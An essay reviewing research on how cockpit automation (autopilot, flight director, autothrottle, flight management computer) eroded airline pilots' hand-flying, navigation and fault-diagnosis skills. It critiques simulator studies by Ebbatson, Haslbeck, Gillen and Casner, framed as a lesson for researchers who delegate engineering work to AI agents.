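# How cockpit automation eroded pilots' flying skill, and what this tells researchers who delegate engineering to AI agents

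## What cockpit automation took over and what pilots still do by hand

Cockpit automation keeps an airliner on its path and at its speed while the pilots choose targets, watch the instruments and talk to air traffic control. Over several decades, it changed airline pilots' work from flying by hand to mostly supervising. Machine-learning researchers have begun a change that looks similar. They hand coding, experiment runs and debugging to AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks with little direction, and then they check the results. Did pilots lose skill, and if so, which skills? Should researchers expect the same?

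Software people have already drawn the comparison. rud.is' *Are We Becoming Children of the MagentAI?* (2025) applies it to tech workers and adds that no regulator requires them to maintain their skills. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies a 1983 paper on industrial control rooms to people who supervise AI agents. Schwab's *Children of the Magenta Line* (2026) calls the analogy exact. It cites one air crash, a memory of his own flying test and a list of warning signs in code reviews, but does not measure anyone's skill. Aviation researchers have measured pilots' skills for decades, so we can check how far the analogy holds.

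Regulators credit automation with a large gain in safety, and nobody in the debate over pilots' loss of skill proposes going back to flying without it. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), says that automation makes routine work more timely and precise, leaves fewer openings for error and frees attention for watching the flight, but that its continuous use does not maintain hand-flying skill. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), a study by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), found that highly automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the generation before them. That comparison does not isolate the effect of automation, since newer aircraft also have better engines and warning systems.

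### Four systems and what each one replaced

A pilot flying in cloud without any of these systems has no horizon to look at, so the pilot reads the angle of the nose and wings off one instrument, then reads the airspeed, the altitude, the heading, and the needles that show how far the aircraft is from a radio beam. The pilot compares each reading with its target value, decides on a correction, moves the flight controls and thrust levers, and starts again. Pilots call this repeated reading of the instruments the scan.

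The autopilot took over moving the controls. A pilot turns a knob to set a heading, altitude or rate of descent, and the autopilot brings the aircraft to that setting and holds it there.

The flight director took over the mental work between reading the instruments and moving the controls. It appears as a pair of bars or a V-shaped symbol on the attitude display, and a pilot who steers the aircraft symbol onto it ends up on the right path. *Flightpath Management* (2022), an FAA guidance document for airlines, describes how a pilot without the director turns to join the localizer, the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline. The pilot must mentally combine airspeed, altitude, bank and pitch with the distance from the beam and the rate at which the aircraft is closing on it. With the director on, the pilot follows one symbol.

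The autothrottle took over the thrust levers, adjusting thrust to hold the speed the pilots select. This also removed a reason for them to look at the airspeed every few seconds.

The flight management computer took over most navigation. Crews used to tune radio beacons, work out their position from bearings and distances, and estimate when to start descending. Now they type in the route before departure, and the computer tracks the aircraft's position, moves from one waypoint to the next, and sends steering commands to the flight director and autopilot. The map display shows the route as a magenta line.

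Airlines already had autopilots, flight directors and autothrottles, but combining them with flight management computers changed the pilot's job. FlightGlobal dates the highly automated cockpit to the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, in the early 1980s. In Air Facts' *Stepping down in automation* (2020), a pilot who flew the 757 for 18 years writes that many pilots failed the conversion course or went back to older aircraft. A senior captain said that in his first week he "felt like a dog watching TV". After the course, both pilots often ended up looking down at the keyboard, one trying to fix what the other had typed.

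### An ordinary flight, and who is flying it

Two pilots share the work. The pilot flying controls the flight path, and the pilot monitoring checks it, works the radio and is ready to step in. Under the FAA's definition, the pilot flying is in control of the aircraft whether the automation is on or off. The pilots usually swap roles from one flight to the next.

On a two-hour flight where the crew uses the automation as much as it can, one pilot loads the route before departure and the other verifies it. On the runway, the autothrottle sets takeoff thrust while the pilot flying steers, raises the nose and follows the flight director's bars into the climb. About half a minute after lift-off, at 1,000 feet, the pilot flying engages the autopilot. For most of the remaining flight, nobody touches the flight controls. The pilots respond to air traffic control by turning a knob to a new heading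 or altitude, or by typing a new route, and the autopilot flies the change. It also makes the turn onto the localizer at the destination.

If the pilot flying disconnects the autopilot at 1,000 feet, the rest of the approach takes about 80 seconds, since an airliner on the usual three-degree slope at 140 knots descends at about 740 feet a minute. Adding the takeoff run, the landing and the braking brings the total to roughly three minutes of hand flying in a 120-minute flight, nearly all of it with the flight director on. The total is lower in thick fog at a suitably equipped runway, where the autopilot also lands the aircraft. The pilots take turns, so each gets those minutes only every other flight.

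Other crews fly more by hand. One pilot who commented on the Air Facts article had flown with colleagues from many airlines, and he described one company culture that favoured engaging the autopilot at 1,000 feet and another that waited until 18,000. According to another reader, a United captain said his crew hand-flew everything below 10,000 feet. A crew that climbed by hand to 18,000 feet at an average of 2,000 feet a minute, and took over again at 10,000 on the way down, would hand-fly for about twenty minutes on the same trip. These are anecdotes and the arithmetic is rough, but they show that company habit can make a several-fold difference in how much pilots fly by hand. The FAA reports from operational data that pilots on average fly by hand for only a small portion of flight time, usually only takeoff and landing.

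### Between full automation and raw data

Pilots can switch most of these systems on and off separately, so they can fly in a range of mixed modes between full automation and raw-data flying, where they fly by hand from the basic instruments without the autopilot or flight director. The first row below is full automation, and the other five are the combinations that the FAA suggests airlines let pilots practise.

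| Flight director | Autopilot | Autothrottle | What the pilot flying still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | Selects targets and modes, and watches |
| On | On | Off | Sets thrust and guards the airspeed |
| On | Off | On | Moves the flight controls to follow the bars |
| On | Off | Off | Follows the bars and sets thrust |
| Off | Off | On | Works out pitch and bank from the instruments, and flies them |
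| Off | Off | Off | All of the above, thrust included |

The last two rows are raw-data flying. It is easy to underestimate how much they differ from the middle rows, because a pilot who says "I hand-flew the departure" may mean either. Air Facts recommended hand-flying with the autopilot off and the flight director on to sharpen the scan. A reader with 24,000 flight hours objected in the comments that with the director on, the pilot's scan only has to follow the director. He wrote that this improves smoothness and coordination but does little for instrument scan, so a pilot who wants the basic skill back has to switch off both the director and the autothrottle. If he is right, the three minutes of hand-flying in an ordinary flight give pilots less than three minutes of practice in that skill.

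The flight management computer adds a choice that the table leaves out. With the autopilot on, a pilot can let it follow the stored route for hours or give it one instruction at a time, such as a heading or a rate of descent. Pilots call these settings modes, and the aircraft behaves very differently depending on which are active.

### Three skills

Cockpit automation affected at least three skills, which need not decline together. Hand control is scanning the instruments and moving the controls to hold a path. Cognitive flying skill is knowing where the aircraft is, what comes next and which instrument is wrong. Monitoring is checking what the automation and the aircraft do against what the crew intended. A pilot might hold altitude to within a few feet without knowing which side of the airport the aircraft is on, or know exactly where it is but fail to notice for a full minute that its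 speed is dropping.

The FAA divides pilots' skills differently. Its circular lists cognitive, psychomotor (physical) and communication skills, and counts monitoring as cognitive. This section treats monitoring separately because automation increased the demand for it. The autopilot, flight director and autothrottle took over much of hand control, and the flight management computer took over much of the navigator's mental work, but each of these systems gave pilots something more to monitor. Pilots got less practice at hand control and navigation, so the three skills are unlikely to have fared the same.

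### Where the worry came from

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described nearly the same division of work in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about control rooms in the process industries, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who consider the human operator unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, chiefly watching the system and taking over when it fails. But physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to move a control and when, so an experienced operator who has only watched for some time may have become an inexperienced one. People are slow to recall knowledge they rarely use, and an operator who has not been controlling the process has no up-to-date picture of its state (Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive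 up to half an hour before a shift to build one). Watching is also difficult, since even motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. These problems all affect the operator at takeover, when something has probably already gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge also concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, and that the first generation of supervisors may be relying on skills from their manual days that later generations will never acquire.

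Bainbridge's five-page paper relies on reasoning and other people's studies; she did not test any pilots. Her description of the work automation leaves to people fits airline practice. According to Flight Safety Foundation, Dave McKenney, a United Airlines captain who directed pilot training programmes for the pilots' union ALPA, told a 2012 conference session that the industry has relied on pilots to step in when an automated system fails.

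The FAA's 1996 study brought the subject from journals to regulators. In April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after its crew and autopilot had worked against each other, killing 264 people. The FAA formed a team with NASA and the European authorities. Before the team finished, an American Airlines 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, and another of the airline's jets clipped treetops short of a runway in Connecticut. The team reviewed accident and incident reports, pilots' own safety reports and research papers, and interviewed manufacturers, airlines and pilots' associations about most of the jet types then in production. For every type discussed, the team heard concerns about mode awareness, meaning whether pilots knew which mode was active. Pilots reported asking "What is it doing now?", and they disagreed about whether to turn the automation on or off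 when a flight became abnormal. According to Hansard (1997), the record of the British Parliament, the team made 51 recommendations.

Evidence of this kind can show that a problem exists across manufacturers and airlines, but not how often it occurs, because pilots choose what to report. The team's summary begins with weaknesses in managing the automation and in awareness of the aircraft's situation. Pilots did not understand the system well enough or lost track of what it was doing, and this worried the team more than how well pilots could still fly by hand.

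In 1996 American Airlines asked Warren VanderBurgh, one of its training captains, to do something about accidents, incidents and violations that seemed to involve dependence on automation. In April 1997 he taught a class in Dallas called "Children of the Magenta Line", which gave the worry about this dependence its popular name. The airline filmed the class, and the recording is still on YouTube. The written accounts agree with one another. Aviation Week's *Training Video from AA* gives the same date and names the central danger as reprogramming the flight management computer when time is short and workload is high. A reader who identified himself as VanderBurgh's junior partner in the classes called the Air Facts account accurate. ijosblog's *Children of the Magenta* (2013) reproduces a slide on which VanderBurgh warned that crews were going back to the autopilot to rescue a deteriorating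 situation, and that no autopilot or autothrottle can recover an aircraft from a critical attitude.

VanderBurgh described three levels of automation: hand flying, giving the autopilot short-term instructions, and putting the flight management computer in charge. He advised pilots to step down a level when things get complicated. If a controller changes the route during a descent, a crew that depends on automation starts typing the change into the computer, and meanwhile the aircraft does something neither pilot has chosen. In the Air Facts version of the lesson, the crew first gives the autopilot a rate of descent and, if necessary, a heading, and only then types. If another aircraft is on a collision course, the pilot flying skips the middle level and flies by hand.

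Air Facts also reports that VanderBurgh's group attributed 68% of the events it studied to mismanaged automation, the talk's best-known figure. The article doesn't give the number of events or explain how the group classified them, so the figure is mainly evidence of what the airline's trainers believed.

The phrase has since changed meaning. Deener notes in *Magenta line*, a column for a US pilots' association, that people now use it for pilots who manage systems but lack the stick-and-rudder skill to fly with authority. VanderBurgh's slide defined the automation-dependent pilot as one who picks the wrong level of automation for the task and loses track of the situation, which even a pilot who flies very well by hand can do. But his remedy of stepping down to hand flying helps only if the pilot can still fly by hand. One commenter on the Air Facts article, who had flown the Boeing 737 for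 almost six years, thought this was already in doubt. He wrote that today's experienced captains are the children VanderBurgh was talking about, and that the new first officers are at ease with the computer but lack the fundamentals of handling. Bainbridge worried about this succession of generations in 1983, but the comment is one pilot's impression, and neither the commenter nor VanderBurgh offered measurements of how well pilots fly by hand.

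## How hand control of the aircraft declines

Since the 1990s, several researchers have tested how well airline pilots fly by hand in simulators with the automation switched off. Most found that pilots who seldom fly by hand do it less accurately. Researchers have had more difficulty showing that lack of practice, rather than age or the type of aircraft, explains the difference.

### Measuring how well a pilot holds a path

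Most of these studies include a raw-data approach on the instrument landing system (ILS). The ILS pairs the localizer with a second radio beam, the glide slope, which marks the descent path. Two pointers on the pilot's display slide along scales marked with dots, and the aircraft is on the path when both are centered. The beams fan out from the runway, so the same sideways error moves the localizer pointer further as the aircraft gets closer.

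European licensing rules allow a pilot to deviate by at most one dot in either direction on each scale, at any point in the approach. This gives an examiner a clear pass or fail, but a pilot would fail for being 1.1 dots off for two seconds and pass after staying 0.9 dots off for the whole approach.

Researchers therefore also calculate the root mean square error (RMSE), which uses every reading. If $x_i$ is the deviation at reading $i$ and there are $n$ readings, then

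$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2}$$

Suppose a simulator records five localizer readings of 0.1, 0.2, −0.2, 0.4 and 0 dots, where positive means right of the centreline. Their squares are 0.01, 0.04, 0.04, 0.16 and 0, which average 0.05, and the square root of that average, the RMSE, is about 0.22 dots. Squaring stops errors to the left from cancelling errors to the right and makes large errors count for more. The pilot who stays at 0.9 dots passes the one-dot test with an RMSE of 0.9. A pilot with four perfect readings and one of 1.1 fails the test but has an RMSE of about 0.49, so the two measures can rank pilots in opposite orders.

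The RMSE also combines two kinds of error, because its square equals the square of the average error plus the square of the standard deviation. In the example, the average error is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2. A pilot who flies steadily to one side of the beam can have the same RMSE as one who weaves across it. Ebbatson therefore analyzed the two kinds of error separately in his doctoral thesis at Cranfield University, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009). Examiners' marks for the approaches he recorded correlated much more closely with the standard deviation of the localizer error (−0.63) than with its average (−0.30), so examiners seem to mind weaving more than a small, steady offset.

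Pilots weave because a large airliner responds late. If the aircraft drifts left of the localizer, the pilot banks right, but the pointer starts to come back only after the bank has changed the heading and the new heading has moved the aircraft sideways. The pilot has to level the wings before the pointer reaches the centre, or the aircraft will cross the beam and need a correction the other way. Speed is even harder to control because large jets are slow to lose speed, their engines lag behind the thrust levers, and a change of thrust also pitches the nose up or down, which disturbs the descent. A practised pilot anticipates these effects and makes small corrections early.

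A pilot's control movements may show a loss of skill before the flight path does. Ebbatson compared trainee airline pilots early and late in a course. They held the path only slightly better at the end, but their control power, a measure of how hard they worked the controls in pitch and roll, had dropped by 60 to 80%. If skill fades in the reverse order, an out-of-practice pilot will for a while hold the same path by working harder, and deviation from the path, measured in dots, will not show the change.

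### Pilots who fly below the standard and trust their skill

In an early comparison from 1995, P. R. Veillette tested airline pilots who flew two versions of the same basic jet, one with electromechanical dials and little automation, the other with electronic displays and much more automation. The pilots tracked a course and flew an instrument approach by hand in a full flight simulator, and those who normally flew the automated version strayed further from the path on several measures. Differences in size or weight can't explain the gap, because the two versions were much the same aircraft. But Ebbatson points out that Veillette did not collect the individual pilots' histories and treated everyone in the automated group as equally short of practice, although some flew much better than others.

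In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010), a US airline captain, tested whether working pilots still met the standard for an airline transport pilot certificate. During recurrent training, 30 airline pilots (17 captains and 13 first officers) flew five manoeuvres in a simulator: a takeoff, an engine failure at the highest speed at which the crew can still decide to abort the takeoff, a holding pattern (circling while waiting for clearance), an ILS approach, and a missed approach (breaking off the landing and climbing away). They had no autothrottle, flight director, map display or advance briefing on the manoeuvres.

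A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5. A 4 meant the pilot had met the certificate standard, a 3 meant minor deviations, promptly corrected, and a 2 meant major deviations, such as a pointer at the end of its scale for more than ten seconds. Every manoeuvre averaged below 4, from 3.2 for takeoff down to less than 2.4 for holding. Pilots normally refer to the basic instruments during takeoff but rarely if ever fly a holding pattern on raw data, so the grades fit the idea that skills fade without use. But a pilot without a map also has to work out where the aircraft is in the holding pattern, so some of the low marks may reflect navigation rather than hand control.

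In a survey, the same pilots all agreed that they could fly a takeoff with an engine failure, an ILS approach and a missed approach on raw data alone, 53% of them strongly and 47% somewhat. Gillen found no correlation between the survey answers and the grades, and concluded that the pilots had a false sense of confidence. Yet about 79% agreed at least somewhat that their basic instrument skills had declined, and in Ebbatson's study 77% thought that flying a highly automated aircraft had weakened their own hand flying. Pilots seem to know that they have lost some skill but underestimate how much.

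One of Gillen's survey questions may explain part of the mismatch. Eighty percent of the pilots strongly agreed that they usually hand-fly below 10,000 feet, but the question did not distinguish flying with the flight director from flying on raw data. Some of them may therefore have had little practice flying on raw data, which is the skill Gillen tested.

Gillen's study shows that these 30 pilots flew below the standard on an unbriefed first attempt, which matters for safety whether or not their skill had declined. The study has no comparison group and no earlier scores for the same pilots, so the decline is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because they all had to fly well enough to earn their licences.

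### Recent practice against career hours

Ebbatson's main experiment tested which kind of experience preserves hand-flying skill. He recruited 66 Boeing 737 pilots, aged 25 to 56, from a British low-fares airline, and later published the work as Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010), *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience*. The pilots flew his test in a simulator straight after their annual licence check. Each began at 3,000 feet with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, and had to slow down, join the localizer and fly the approach in a crosswind. The cloud was lower than reported, so the pilot then had to fly a missed approach.

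Examiners judged that 78% of the pilots flew to the standard the airline wanted and that 22% were tolerable but notably weaker, even though every pilot had just passed the licence check.

Total career hours did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance, but recent practice correlated with some. Ebbatson counted the approaches each pilot had flown in the past month with the autopilot off from about the start of the final descent. The average was three and the maximum ten. Among pilots with similar total hours, those who had flown more of these approaches held a steadier airspeed in the test (a correlation of −0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between pilots). They also moved the controls less. The number of approaches did not correlate significantly with how closely pilots followed the localizer or the glide slope.

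Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than hand flying accumulated over a career, but his statistics support this less firmly than they seem to. He found twelve significant correlations between performance and recent practice, and six between performance and career hours on older, less automated aircraft. But the thesis reports p = 0.005 for a correlation of −0.381 with recent practice and p = 0.010 for an almost identical one, −0.380, with career hours. This happens when a researcher uses a one-sided test, which counts only results in the predicted direction, for one set of correlations and a two-sided test for the other. By our calculation, using a two-sided test for both would leave five significant correlations for recent practice and six for career hours. Ebbatson had about 74 measures to test, so three or four would probably have been significant by chance.

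The airspeed result easily survives this correction (p is about 0.003). It is also the only surviving result, for either kind of experience, about what the aircraft did rather than how the pilot moved the controls. Pilots with more career hours on older aircraft used the controls more smoothly, especially the rudder during the missed approach, but did not keep to the path or speed more accurately. So recent practice probably matters for speed control, but Ebbatson's data don't show whether it matters more than a long career of hand flying for everything else.

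Cause and effect could also be reversed, because pilots on the same fleet have some choice about when to disconnect the autopilot. Those who fly well may enjoy hand flying and do it more often. Ebbatson noted that pilots' attitudes to risk and to hand flying may affect how much they practise. He suggested repeating the work with long-haul pilots, who fly so few approaches that the effect should be larger.

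### Long-haul captains and short-haul first officers

Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, took up the suggestion with a large European airline. To compare extremes, they tested 27 long-haul captains with many flight hours but few recent landings, and 30 young short-haul first officers who landed several times a week. The team chose the pilots at random and the airline put the session on their work schedules, so strong pilots could not select themselves into the sample. Two captains fell ill and were replaced by volunteers.

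Each session simulated the end of a flight into Munich and took place at night or in the early morning. The pilot broke off the first approach and came round for a second. The autopilot then failed as planned, and the pilot had to fly the second approach and land without it or the flight director. Another airline pilot, working with the researchers, sat in the other seat with instructions to cooperate but stay passive. The researchers measured deviations from the localizer between 3,000 and 50 feet, and from the glide slope between 3,000 and 200 feet. This part of the descent takes roughly four minutes.

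| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 27 | 30 |
| Simulated aircraft | Airbus A340-600 | Airbus A320-200 |
| Average age | 50.4 | 30.4 |
| Average career flight hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Average largest deviation right of the localizer (dots) | 0.65 | 0.30 |
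| Average largest deviation above the glide slope (dots) | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Average localizer RMSE | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| Average glide slope RMSE | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Pilots outside the one-dot limit | 7 | 2 |

The last row is the weakest evidence in the table. It shows that 26% of the captains would have failed a licence check on this approach, against 7% of the first officers, but that is only nine pilots in total. If those nine failures had fallen at random among the 57 pilots, a split at least this uneven would have come up about 7% of the time (our own calculation, with a two-sided Fisher exact test). Most researchers would not call that a reliable difference.

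On the continuous measures, the first officers clearly flew more accurately than the captains. The captains' average RMSE was about two and a half times the first officers' on the localizer and more than twice theirs on the glide slope. Haslbeck and colleagues compared the groups with a Mann-Whitney test, which pairs every captain with every first officer and counts how often each group's member does better. We calculate from the published statistics that the captain had the lower localizer RMSE in only about 4% of pairs, and the smaller maximum deviation to the right of the localizer in about 9%. If the two groups flew equally well, a difference as large as either of these would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

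The RMSE figures need some caution for two reasons. The test statistics fit a sample of 52 pilots (23 captains and 29 first officers), although the researchers state that they calculated RMSE for all 57. The values also look too small to be in dots. Over a four-minute approach, a single ten-second excursion that peaks at 0.65 dots would by itself produce an RMSE of about 0.08, three times the captains' average. The comparison between the two groups still holds if the researchers scaled both groups' numbers in the same way, and the largest deviations, which do include all 57 pilots, show a difference in the same direction.

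The captains also varied much more than the first officers did. Twenty of the 27 stayed within the limit throughout, and the other seven went outside it at least once. A typical long-haul captain in this sample could still fly an acceptable approach by hand, but had less margin for a gust or a distraction.

Haslbeck's team attributed the gap mainly to everyday flying practice, but the two groups differed in other ways too. The captains were 20 years older, though the team cited earlier research in which experienced pilots' landing skills did not decline strongly. The captains also flew the A340, which weighs more than four times as much as the other group's aircraft. The team argued that Airbus gives both types similar cockpits and similar rates of roll and pitch, and that the A340's inertia might even help in gusty wind.

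They were less careful in accounting for training, reasoning that the difference must come from daily flying because all pilots at the airline get the same simulator lessons. But they reported that the captains' last two simulator sessions had concentrated on command decisions, while the first officers had reportedly practised flying by hand. Some of the first officers' advantage may therefore come from recent simulator practice. That would still be an effect of practice, but it would weaken the case that ordinary flights maintain the skill.

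### Separating practice from age, aircraft and choice

Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, separated the effects of age and rank from those of practice by adding the two missing groups. They randomly selected 126 airline pilots in four groups: short-haul first officers, short-haul captains, long-haul first officers and long-haul captains. Each pilot flew a raw-data ILS approach in a simulator. If age or years since flight school caused the decline, captains should fly worse than first officers on both fleets, and fleet should matter little. If lack of practice caused it, long-haul pilots of both ranks should fly worse.

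Haslbeck and Hörmann found that fleet was the strongest predictor of performance, with long-haul pilots flying less accurately. Recent flight practice predicted performance significantly better than time since flight school, total flight hours or hours on the aircraft type. This is the best evidence that hand control depends on recent use, and it is stronger than Ebbatson's comparison of recent and career experience.

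The fleet comparison also partly addresses the concern that good pilots choose to practise more. A short-haul pilot can choose whether to leave the autopilot on, but a long-haul captain who makes three or four landings a month cannot choose to make sixteen. Pilots may have some say in which fleet they join, but weaker hand-flyers would need to have a strong tendency to move to long-haul to produce differences this large.

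Aircraft type is harder to rule out with these data, since long-haul fleets fly bigger aircraft. But Veillette's and Ebbatson's results don't depend on heavy aircraft being harder to fly accurately. Veillette compared two cockpits on essentially the same jet. Ebbatson tested all his pilots on the same Boeing 737 simulator and found that those with more recent practice held their speed better.

Relying on volunteers could bias the studies in the other direction. Haslbeck's team suspected that skilled pilots are more likely to volunteer, which would make the loss of skill look smaller than it is. Ebbatson tested only volunteers who had just completed a licence check, so his sample probably lacked the weakest pilots. The 2014 and 2016 studies used random samples, which largely removes this bias, at least for one large European airline in 2014 and for the pilots Haslbeck and Hörmann could draw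 on in 2016.

Some results don't fit the pattern of decline. Gillen expected the 18 pilots of narrow-body aircraft, who may make 12 to 15 takeoffs and landings in a 20-hour assignment, to fly better than the 12 pilots of wide-body aircraft, who typically make two. He found no significant difference. He suggested that the wide-body pilots' longer experience in older aircraft had offset the narrow-body pilots' more recent practice. A simpler explanation may be that a five-point grade on 30 pilots is too crude to detect a difference. The 2014 study shows that a strong difference in accuracy can nearly vanish when a researcher sorts pilots into pass and fail. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, 2014) also found pilots' hand control mostly intact.

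All of these studies are cross-sectional, meaning they compare different pilots at one moment instead of following the same pilots over time. Haslbeck and Hörmann, for example, observed a difference between groups and inferred the erosion named in the subtitle of *Flying the Needles*. Ebbatson proposed testing the same pilots repeatedly as they moved from older aircraft to highly automated ones, but warned that such a study would be expensive and would lose participants. Without one, researchers can say that pilots with little recent practice fly less accurately, but not how many months the difference takes to appear or whether it keeps growing.

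More recent figures from airlines do not show whether pilots' handling has worsened. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), an article in the aviation training press, reports an analysis at one large airline in which 30% of pilots made excessive, back-and-forth rudder inputs after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Ebbatson's control measures would pick up this kind of rough handling, but the article gives no figure for an earlier year or a comparison group, so the 30% could be a new problem or an old one that the airline had not looked for.

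## How navigation and fault diagnosis decline

Pilots flying on raw data, without the flight management computer and the alerting system, have to navigate and spot failed instruments themselves as well as control the aircraft by hand. Researchers who took these systems away concluded that cognitive flying skill fades faster than hand control. Their evidence was a handful of small studies, and some of the people they tested were not pilots.

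### What people forget in four months

Psychologists were studying how people forget flying skills before airliners had flight management computers. In *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills*, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained two groups in an aircraft simulator, giving one group twice as much training as the other. After four months without practice, both groups had forgotten enough of the procedures, meaning set sequences of separate actions, for the loss to be practically important. They lost much less of their manual control. Some of those losses were statistically significant, but none was large enough to matter in flight.

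Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, concluded from this result that pilots need to learn hand control thoroughly and then practise it occasionally, but need to practise cognitive skills often, however well they learned them. He saw the same thinking in US rules, which let a pilot fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but allow a gap of only six months before flying on instruments. He told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like tying shoes or riding a bike, whereas a cognitive skill "requires you to stop and think about the situation".

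In *Degradation of Learned Skills* (1972), Gardlin and Sitterley of Boeing reviewed the research for NASA, which wanted to know what astronauts would forget on missions lasting months or years. They agreed that people retain continuous tasks, such as tracking a moving target, better than procedures. But they thought this was mainly because of how the tasks are organized, and rejected the idea, suggested by the bike comparison, that there are two kinds of skill with different rates of forgetting. While a pilot follows the localizer, the pointer always shows which way to correct, but nothing on the panel prompts the pilot to set the next course. If they are right, people should forget most where they have to remember, without a cue, that something needs doing.

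Gardlin and Sitterley also summarized an earlier review by Naylor and Briggs, which covered some 60 years of experiments. More initial training improved retention, but the benefit shrank as the break grew longer and eventually disappeared. The largest drop in performance came on the first attempt after the break. A pilot in an emergency gets only that first attempt, so a test that allows a warm-up will underestimate the loss of skill.

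### Sixteen 747 pilots without their computer

Unlike the people in the 1971 experiment, who stopped flying altogether, airline pilots fly constantly, and their airlines expect them to keep track of what the automation does. For example, when the flight management computer calculates where to begin the descent, the crew should check the result with a rough calculation. Casner and his colleagues thought this checking might preserve pilots' cognitive skills even if they never navigated without the computer.

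The study's 16 volunteers were seven captains and nine first officers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. They averaged 17,844 flight hours, 623 of them in the past year. All 16 reported considerable early training in raw-data flying and in navigating by radio beacon. Only two said they ever switched off both the autopilot and the flight director to stay sharp, and none practised navigating by beacon.

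Each pilot spent about five hours at NASA, mostly in a 747 simulator. They flew into Memphis, where most of them had never landed. Another 747 pilot, working with the researchers, sat in the other seat and did routine tasks on request, but gave no advice and pointed out nothing unusual.

In the navigation test, the pilots navigated without the flight management computer and its map. They used VORs, ground radio beacons that let a pilot find the aircraft's bearing. The pilot tunes to a beacon, dials in a course and follows a needle, then repeats this at the next waypoint.

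All but one of the pilots tuned the beacon correctly, and all but one flew to it. Nobody strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed. The trouble started later in the procedure:

- Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud, and then did not descend to it. Between them they missed five altitude assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet.
- Four pilots did not set the final approach course. The same four passed at least two nautical miles east of the missed approach point, where a pilot who cannot see the runway must break off the landing.
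- Another three announced that they had reached the missed approach point when they were at least three nautical miles away from it.
- Three descended below the lowest altitude the procedure allowed.
- Six did not fly the published heading after breaking off the approach.

Only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without an error of this kind.

The pilots failed to go back to the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next, though they still remembered how to use the beacons. Gardlin and Sitterley's account predicts errors in these steps, because the flight management computer normally does most of them and no needle prompts pilots to do them.

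These errors are limited evidence for two reasons. Casner's team had no earlier scores for the pilots and no comparison group that still navigated by beacon, so they inferred the decline from the pilots' memories of thorough training. Also, in airline service the pilot monitoring would probably have caught some of the mistakes, such as a captain reading out an altitude but not descending to it.

### Four steps in handling a fault

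The researchers also gave each pilot three instrument failures, having secretly disabled the warnings that normally alert a crew to them. In one failure the pilot's altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, and in another the pilot's heading indicator was off. In both cases other cockpit instruments still read correctly. In the remaining failure the researchers blocked the pitot-static system, the tubes and ports that sense air pressure, so every airspeed display showed the same wrong speed.

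A pilot has to notice that something is wrong, cross-check it against other instruments, diagnose the fault, and avoid its consequences, which in these cases were leaving the assigned altitude or heading, or coming close to a stall. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots managed each step.

| Step | Lagging altimeter | Wrong heading | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed, and said so | 16 | 15 | 16 |
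| Cross-checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Avoided the consequence | 4 | 10 | 1 |

Nearly every pilot noticed every fault. But 12 of the 16 followed the faulty altimeter, against the commands of the flight director, until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude and set off an alert. Thirteen pilots diagnosed that fault, so at least nine of the 12 must have done so, either too late or only with the help of the alert.

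Cross-checking may have helped. All five pilots who were not seen checking another altimeter left their altitude, compared with seven of the 11 who were. But the numbers are small, and we calculate that chance alone would produce a split like this about 18% of the time. The researchers counted a cross-check only if the pilot mentioned it or turned to look, so they could have missed quick glances. That may be why more pilots diagnosed the altimeter fault than were seen cross-checking.

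When the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stick shaker went off. This device shakes the control column when the aircraft is close to a stall, a loss of lift from the wings. Cross-checking the displays could not reveal the true speed because they all had the same error. Fourteen pilots responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots had no more than two warnings before they sorted out the problem, and the other half had between four and 13. The crew of Air France 447 had also lost reliable airspeed readings before their aircraft stalled in 2009.

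These results are worrying, but it is harder to show that pilots had become worse at diagnosing faults. Thirteen of the 16 pilots reported considerable early training with puzzling instrument readings. Seven said they practised at least sometimes in recurrent training, but they handled the faults no better than the others. Casner's team suggested that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures, which would not prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones. If so, some of these pilots may never have had a general skill in diagnosing faults.

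### Wandering thoughts and lost skill

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something broader about the flight, such as planning ahead, or something unrelated. The pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight in 20% of their answers when the flight management computer was navigating, and in 5% when they had to navigate by beacon.

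Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Casner's team took this to mean that pilots lose the skill the computer replaced if they think about other things while it flies, but keep it if they follow along.

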